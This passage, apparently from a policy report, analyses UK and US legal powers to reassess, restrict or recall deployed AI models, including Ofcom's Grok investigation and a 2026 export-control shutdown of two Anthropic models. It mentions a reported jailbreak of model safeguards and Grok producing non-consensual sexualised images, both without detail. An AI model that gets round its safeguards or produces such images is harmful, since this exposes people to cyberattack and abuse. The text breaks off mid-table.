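The most workable test is probably whether the new model could materially change a risk that the assessment has to cover. An image model that can now produce convincing pictures of real people would easily meet that test. A model that is better at finding software flaws is a harder case, because hacking itself isn't on the Act's list of priority offences, but fraud is, and criminals often break into computers to commit it.

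In the Model X example, the provider discovers on 1 July that a new agent tool raises the model's hacking score to 55%. Suppose the provider also runs a chatbot on Model X that searches the web. The provider hasn't changed anything, so the duty to assess a change in advance doesn't apply. The duty to keep the assessment up to date might apply, but it has no fixed deadline for this kind of discovery. Since the chatbot is a search service, the provider could also argue that its assessment only has to cover illegal material in search results.

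If a company runs a chatbot on a model developed by another company, only the operator has duties under the Act. The operator may not know that it has something to reassess, because a developer can replace a model while keeping its name, as DeepSeek did.

### From an information notice to a fine

Ofcom usually starts by asking for documents. It can demand a copy of the provider's risk assessment through a legally binding information notice. It can also require the provider to carry out a test or demonstrate how its systems work, which would let Ofcom see how a chatbot responds to particular requests. But Ofcom can use this power only for its work under the Act, so it couldn't demand a test of a model's hacking skills out of general concern.

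Ofcom can fine providers that ignore its notices. 4chan, a message board based in the US, ignored two, one asking for its risk assessment and the other for its revenue. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* (2025). The daily penalty could add at most £6,000. In September 2026 Ofcom fined Xgroovy, a pornography provider, £30,000 for ignoring a notice, on top of £700,000 for lacking effective age checks (Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*).

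If the evidence suggests a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional notice with its reasons, and the provider can respond in full. Ofcom then makes its final decision. If it finds a breach, it issues a confirmation decision, which can require the provider to take specific steps, pay a fine or both.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with £5 billion in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £500 million. That percentage is more than three times the maximum the European Commission can impose on a model provider under the AI Act. Since April 2026, a provider that disobeys a confirmation decision about intimate images also commits a criminal offence, as Osborne Clarke explains.

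Ofcom reported in October 2025 that several services had blocked users in the UK instead of adopting the safety measures it recommends. For those users, a block has much the same effect as withdrawing the service, although Ofcom hadn't ordered a withdrawal. Ofcom keeps these services on a watchlist because a block based on a user's internet address is easy to lift and fairly easy to evade.

### How a court can cut off a service

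A foreign company with no assets in the UK can ignore a fine, so the Act lets Ofcom ask a court to impose "business disruption measures" on other companies that the service depends on. Those companies have more reason to obey a British court.

A service restriction order, under section 144, applies to companies that support or promote the service. They include payment firms, advertising services and search engines that display it. Ofcom has to show that the provider has broken an enforceable duty and is still breaking it. It must also show one of the following:

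- The provider hasn't taken the steps that a confirmation decision required.
- The provider hasn't paid its fine, where the decision required no such steps.
- The provider would probably ignore a confirmation decision if Ofcom issued one.
- The circumstances of the breach or the risk of harm justify going to court without waiting for the normal procedure.

The last two grounds mean that Ofcom doesn't always have to issue a confirmation decision first. A separate ground covers a user-to-user or search service that keeps ignoring a notice to deal with terrorism or child sexual abuse material.

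An access restriction order goes further because it applies to companies that can restrict access to the service, such as internet providers and app stores. Under section 146, Ofcom needs the same grounds as for a service restriction order. It must also show either that such an order "was not sufficient to prevent significant harm" to people in the UK, or that it probably wouldn't be. Cutting off a service's income is therefore the default first step, but Ofcom can skip it if losing that income wouldn't prevent the harm, as would be the case with a free chatbot that someone runs as a hobby.

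Both orders have an interim form for cases where Ofcom hasn't yet established a breach. To get an interim order, Ofcom has to show that a breach is likely and that the possible harm is too serious to wait for proof.

| Order | Who has to act | What Ofcom has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Service restriction order (section 144) | Payment firms, advertising services, search engines and other supporting companies | A continuing breach and one of the further grounds |
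| Interim service restriction order (section 145) | The same companies | A likely breach and harm too serious to wait |
| Access restriction order (section 146) | Internet providers, app stores and others that control access | The grounds for a service restriction order, and that such an order was or would be too weak |
| Interim access restriction order (section 147) | The same companies | A likely breach, harm too serious to wait, and that restricting support was or would be too weak |

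The court makes its own judgement on whether to impose an order. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), it may do so only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. It must consider the interests of the provider, the companies that would have to act and the service's users. Blocking a chatbot that millions of people use for work would therefore take much stronger evidence than blocking a site that exists to make illegal images.

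It is unclear whether Ofcom could use a service restriction order against a model's supplier. The Act defines supporting services as those that directly or indirectly facilitate the regulated service. A cloud company that hosts a chatbot seems to fit that definition, and a developer that supplies the chatbot's model through a programming interface might too. If a court agreed, it could order the developer to stop supplying that chatbot. The developer could still sell the model to other customers, because the order would apply to the chatbot service rather than the model.

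People can also usually get round a block by internet providers by using a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Removing a chatbot from app stores may matter more, since many people use chatbots mainly on their phones, but this doesn't by itself delete the app from phones that already have it.

Ofcom doesn't appear to have sought any of these orders over a chatbot. It is less clear whether it has sought one against another kind of service. The accounts of its cases against 4chan and Xgroovy mention fines and daily penalties but no application to a court.

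### Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok

According to Mann, Ofcom contacted X about Grok on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented users from seeing illegal images, removed such images quickly and kept children away from pornography. X soon introduced measures to stop the Grok account on its platform from creating intimate images of people.

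The investigation has moved slowly since then. On 14 October, Ofcom reported that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. After nine months, it had not issued a provisional notice, so a final decision was still at least two steps away.

Ofcom has dropped one part of its investigation into X. It had found that people using some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving that they were adults, and X fixed this. The rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and how X handles users' reports and complaints.

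The separate Grok app is more relevant to chatbots in general, because Ofcom had said publicly in January that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on the app. Ofcom still held talks with xAI, and the company, now called SpaceXAI, blocked users from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. The company later stopped people with UK internet addresses from using the app to generate, view or share pornographic images. It also barred its companion chatbots, including Ani, from sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

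So Ofcom obtained restrictions on a product that it could not fully regulate. It's hard to know how far that would work in other cases, because SpaceXAI was under intense public pressure, its sister company was already under investigation, and ministers were preparing to change the law. A developer with less to lose could have refused. According to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters had also found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people after being told that they hadn't consented. The article doesn't date the test, so the result may not reflect the latest restrictions, but it suggests that someone needs to monitor compliance with such promises, as Ofcom plans to do here.

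### What Ofcom's powers cannot reach

The Grok case was about pictures that are illegal to share, but a model can be capable of hacking without producing any content that the Act regulates. If Model X's provider sold access only through a programming interface, or through a one-to-one chatbot with no web search, Ofcom would have no grounds to ask for the model's test results, let alone to have it blocked, even with the 55% score.

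Ministers could partly close this gap by making regulations under section 216A. The regulations could require a provider to assess how people might use its chatbot for fraud or terrorism, and that assessment would have to take account of what the model can do. If a new skill like the one discovered in Model X made fraud easier, the provider might then have to add a filter. But ministers couldn't use this power to make a provider deal with loss of control, or with a dangerous ability that had no link to illegal content or a priority offence.

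Models with downloadable weights are even harder to restrict. The text tabled in March defines an AI service as an internet service, so a model that someone runs on their own computer doesn't count as one. Ofcom could act against a website that offers the model to the public as a chatbot, if that site falls within the Act, but not against copies on people's own computers.

A site where users upload models for others to download may be a user-to-user service, since the Act's definition of content is wide enough to include data files. That would give Ofcom a way to have illegal files removed, but most model weights aren't illegal to share, however dangerous the model's capabilities.

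The clearest exception is the new offence covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke explains that it is partly aimed at AI models optimised to produce such material, which earlier law did not cover. Because the offence includes possession, the police can pursue anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of such a model. They would still have to find each holder, and the offence doesn't apply to a general-purpose model just because someone could misuse it.

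### Proposals for a UK frontier AI law

Regulating the models themselves would require a new bill. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government hasn't introduced a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 didn't list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

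The government's current plans for legislation concentrate on children. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records a statement on protecting children online by the culture and digital secretary, Lisa Nandy, on 8 September, the day after the AI update. She promised a bill requiring devices to have built-in protections against nude images, and a "more robust and comprehensive package of measures" within twelve months, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026). The package may cover more products and services than the government first proposed, but it is not a plan to regulate frontier models.

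Some arguments favour building on the Online Safety Act instead of starting again. Ofcom already has investigators, a tested procedure and a way to reach foreign companies through payment firms and app stores. By January 2026 it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, according to Mondaq. Ministers already have the power to bring more chatbots under the Act.

Extending the Act to every chatbot would still leave out models that businesses use through a programming interface, the usual way to connect a model to their own software. The UK would also still have no duty like the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the model itself. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to do such evaluations, but it relies on developers to grant access and has no statutory power to demand it. If the institute retested a released model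 and found it too dangerous, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it couldn't order anyone to take the model offline.

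## How US export controls took two released models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got two Anthropic models switched off worldwide, three days after their release, by telling the company that it needed an export licence.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the government arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

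*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He didn't explain why the requirement was necessary. It applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaching it.

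The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the US, including those on Anthropic's own staff, so blocking internet addresses outside the US would not have been enough. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its older models online. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as taking effect immediately.

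The government was reportedly concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the bypass method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that probably no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

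It isn't clear whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions neither request and calls the order a misunderstanding.

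### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there were now appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, so the organisations didn't have to sort staff by nationality. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100.

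Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained its new filter against the reported method. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the department's letter, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

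Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing.
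- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Unlike the EU's duty to report serious incidents, the second promise applies to a jailbreak before anyone has suffered harm. But it binds only Anthropic, which also judges what is "significant". The website Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. If so, Anthropic could face another shutdown for breaking a promise.

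Not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access as soon as the legal controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its wider group of partners.

### What export-control law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can usually check the published rules to see whether they need a licence to export an item to a particular country.

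An "is informed" letter works faster because it takes effect at once, without public consultation. In it, BIS tells one company, in confidence, that a named item now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters concerned specific customers, and broader public restrictions often followed. No earlier letter was as broad as the one sent to Anthropic, which applied to every foreign national in the world.

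Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Exporting without a required licence carries civil penalties. If the breach is wilful, the Act also allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison for each. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so the total penalty could have been very large if each unlicensed user counted as a separate violation.

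### Did the letter fit the rules it cited?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter and doubts that they support it. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or be used for military intelligence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The section applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter also covered people from other countries, such as a Canadian nurse or a Japanese student. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help.

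Commerce could reply that nobody can tell who is really using an online account, so only a worldwide control would keep the models from Chinese or Russian intelligence. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers abroad, but much weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knows.

The second basis is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence, so Congress clearly expected letters of this kind. But the interim controls are for technologies that the government has identified under subsection (a), which requires a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

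S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law didn't require one. He was probably right about "is informed" letters in general, but for a letter that relies on section 4817, Commerce would still have to show that an earlier process had identified the technology. It could cite a 2018 consultation that listed artificial intelligence among possible emerging technologies, but listing a broad category in a consultation is much less specific than identifying two models.

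Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this option plausible. It seems less promising to me, because Anthropic's best argument on the next question is that its customers never receive the model, and a company can hardly have published something that nobody has received. The exception fits open-weight models much better and would probably exempt most of them from these controls, although they are the hardest models to recall.

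### Is using a hosted model an export?

The regulations clearly cover some transfers of a model. Its weights are the actual technology, so sending them to a data centre abroad would be an export, and giving a foreign employee in San Francisco direct access to them would probably be a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could therefore exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

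An ordinary customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the source code. If the customer is abroad, only the answer leaves the country. Serving a foreign customer inside the US is a deemed export only if Anthropic "releases" technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

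Commerce has at least two possible answers. First, it could argue that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a competitor can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers copy capabilities this way, which is called distillation.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code controlled technology, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for a model. The comparison doesn't settle the question for customers abroad, because sending object code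 out of the country can still be an export, though those customers don't receive even the object code.

Commerce's other answer is that some of the replies are themselves technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover instructions for a cyberattack. This theory would avoid the question of release, since the customer plainly receives the reply. But a recipe or a translation isn't controlled technology, so the theory would support a ban only on certain replies, whereas the letter required a licence for the models themselves. To justify that broader requirement, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate controlled replies from the rest, which is disputed.

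In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Lawmakers seem to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, although a bill can also confirm what the law already says. Still, the regulations probably don't cover ordinary use of a hosted model. If a court agreed, it would have to conclude that the letter couldn't bar most customers from using Fable 5.

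Anthropic could therefore have read the letter more narrowly, kept the weights in the US and away from foreign employees, and continued to serve its customers. But it would have risked criminal penalties by relying on an untested interpretation when the government evidently read the letter more broadly.

Commerce might have done better to use section 744.6 of the same regulations, which restricts services that US persons perform for foreign military-intelligence bodies, whether or not anything is exported or released. That section would still have been a poor basis for cutting off every foreigner.

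### Could Commerce have put the models on the control list?

BIS could also have classified the models on its public control list. The Biden administration created an entry for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Exporting such weights would have required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions.

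BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule underlying this route. It didn't formally remove the entry until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats the route as closed because BIS had supposedly rescinded the rule in May 2025. Relying on the entry would still have meant reviving a policy that the administration had publicly rejected.

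It wouldn't have solved the main problem anyway, because the entry controlled weights, which Anthropic's customers don't receive. To stop people from using a hosted model, Commerce would still have had to establish that using it is an export.

### What notice, reasons and court review did Anthropic have?

Anthropic had no formal notice and no right to comment before the order took effect. On the day of the order, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, although it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the letter. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI, which assesses models for the department.

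The company could apply for a licence, but that is a poor way to dispute whether the licence requirement is lawful. The normal route to court is also limited, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which US courts can set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court considered a similar exemption in an older export law and accepted that people could still bring constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers. The dispute over "release" fits the second kind, but a complaint that Commerce had weighed the evidence badly probably wouldn't.

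Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Fortune (2026) notes, open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose litigation software relied on Fable 5, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

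Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick is free to impose them again, which can be enough for a US court to keep hearing a case. There appears to have been no public ruling as of early December 2026.

### How far did this resemble a recall?

For users, the shutdown worked like a recall of a hosted product. Anthropic used the same term when it objected to "recalling a commercial model". The table compares the letter with a request for withdrawal or recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

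| | Commerce's letter | Request under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reportedly, a way past Fable 5's safeguards; legally, a risk of military-intelligence use | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Evidence | None in the letter | No fixed standard, but a court would expect strong evidence |
| Who loses access | On paper, foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | Customers in the EU |
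| Chance to respond first | None guaranteed | Normally at least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Way back | A licence or a new letter | None set out in the article, though the provider can offer binding commitments on systemic risk |

The biggest difference from a product recall is that the remedy matched the danger poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The shutdown protected people against misuse inside the US only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. If it could have, it could have kept serving Fable 5, with the same gap in its safeguards, to every US citizen. Developers now have a reason to build nationality checks, and if they do, a future order might do even less about the flaw that prompted it.

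A recall also normally specifies what the manufacturer must repair. The official who spoke to Axios said that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic couldn't meet by improving the model. Anthropic eventually got the model back online by adding a new filter and making a set of promises, neither of which had been requested in the first letter.

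The best argument for the government's action is that Commerce moved far faster than the Commission could through its ordinary procedure. A mistaken shutdown can end within weeks, whereas a successful attack on a power grid may do lasting damage. But the shutdown also took a tool away from network defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent.

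Commerce could have acted almost as quickly while giving brief reasons, setting an expiry date and hearing the company within days. It would also have needed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the US has no trusted, standardised process for making that judgement and no proportionate remedies.

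Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could produce the same results. A common scale would be useful, but these companies have an interest in high thresholds, so the government would need to test the scores itself.

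### What has happened since

There is no public sign that Commerce had sent a similar letter about another AI model by early December 2026. The letters are confidential, so it could have sent one that went unreported. A company would struggle to hide the shutdown of a popular model, but it could quietly delay a release.

The threat alone may influence other developers. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's June executive order. Under that order, developers can voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It isn't known whether Anthropic's experience influenced that choice.

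In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power, which took effect on the 19th. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. BIS can also impose this requirement through individual letters.

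The rule regulates remote use by regulating the chips, which someone has to physically ship. Commerce had no such shipment to rely on in its letter to Anthropic, and the new rule doesn't settle whether a customer who types a question into a hosted model has received an export.

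## What other US federal law can and cannot do

No US federal statute requires a developer to reassess a general-purpose model after release, and none lets an agency recall a model because it has proved too dangerous. If the provider of Model X, the hypothetical hosted model, discovered the 55% hacking score, no federal AI law would require the provider to test further, tell the government or limit access. An agency that wanted to intervene would have to use a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

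### Deceptive and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

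If Model X's provider kept advertising the model as useless to hackers after its own test had shown otherwise, the FTC could treat that as deception. But the provider could comply by changing the advertisement, without taking the model offline.

The FTC's power over unfair practices might cover the model itself. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for software that fraudsters used to create cheques on other people's accounts. The FTC could argue that a provider acts unfairly if it knows that criminals are using its model and does nothing. But the agency has since become more cautious. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, reasoning that a tool shouldn't be condemned just because it could be misused. Model X's provider would cite that decision in its defence.

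The FTC has made companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models built from the photos of users it had allegedly misled. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent. These orders stopped companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have used, so they are poor precedents for deleting a lawfully trained model that is good at hacking.

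In a closer case from 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and had neither tested its accuracy before use nor monitored it afterwards. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such systems for surveillance. The case suggests that failing to reassess an AI system can be an unfair practice if people are harmed. However, Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on that theory. Rite Aid was also using the system on its own customers rather than supplying a model to others. In an emergency, the FTC would have to ask a court for an injunction.

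### Is a model a consumer product?

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard to report it immediately, which normally means within 24 hours. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can then order the company to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or refund buyers. AI law lacks this kind of reporting duty. Under a similar rule for models, the authorities would have heard about Model X on 2 July instead of 20 August.

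The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" for consumers' use and addresses risks of death, injury and illness. A model in a data centre is hard to describe as an article, and hacking usually causes financial loss rather than physical harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but that case concerned liability for harm under state law and doesn't give the Consumer Product Safety Commission power over chatbots.

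Federal agencies can already have software recalled when it is part of a product they regulate. In December 2023, after the road safety regulator investigated, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their Autopilot software, mostly over the internet. A similar recall could cover a language model built into a car's controls, but it wouldn't affect the model's other uses.

### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

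The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act is an awkward way to halt production because Congress designed it to secure supplies. The president could perhaps reserve Model X's capacity for government use, but the Act limits control of the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defence.

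The Act's power to gather information has been more useful for AI. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could revive the reporting duty, but it wouldn't let the government take a model offline. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

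The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president ban transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest in property, so the Act would not normally cover the sale of an American model to American customers. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A provider could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too.

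Foreign models are more exposed to restriction under this Act. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the US and, later, from updating it. People who already had the software could keep using it, so Commerce stopped sales without recalling the product. Commerce could probably ban a hosted Chinese chatbot in the same way, but its case would depend on Chinese control of the service as well as what the model can do.

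### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The government can also stop buying a model and bar its contractors from using it. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026 because of restrictions on Claude's use rather than any dangerous capability. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its removal from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work.

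Hegseth had made designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under the statute that required sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

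On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

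Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. There is no sign of a decision by early December.

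The majority's broad reading might also cover a model with weak safeguards, since someone who jailbreaks a model arguably manipulates how it works. Even then, the government could only remove the model from its own supply chain, and Anthropic, for example, could keep selling Claude to everyone else.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Without a recall law, the government relies mainly on cooperation. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the centre's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can therefore retest a released model if the developer cooperates, but it can't demand access or order a fix.

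On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

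The next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC could give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that publicly promises an audit and skips it may be deceiving its customers. The agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which would be easier if the promise appeared on a product page than in the accord.

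### Bills that would let the government stop a model

In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to require testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over any requested material, including code and model weights. Deploying a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would run the tests (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

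Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would have to take part in the tests to supply a model, but they would not have to pass them. A developer could apparently keep selling a model that showed alarming hacking ability. The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight. That plan could recommend licensing, but Congress would have to act on it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess their safeguards. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

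A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by helping with a weapon or evading human control. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out this timetable for an order:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too urgent |
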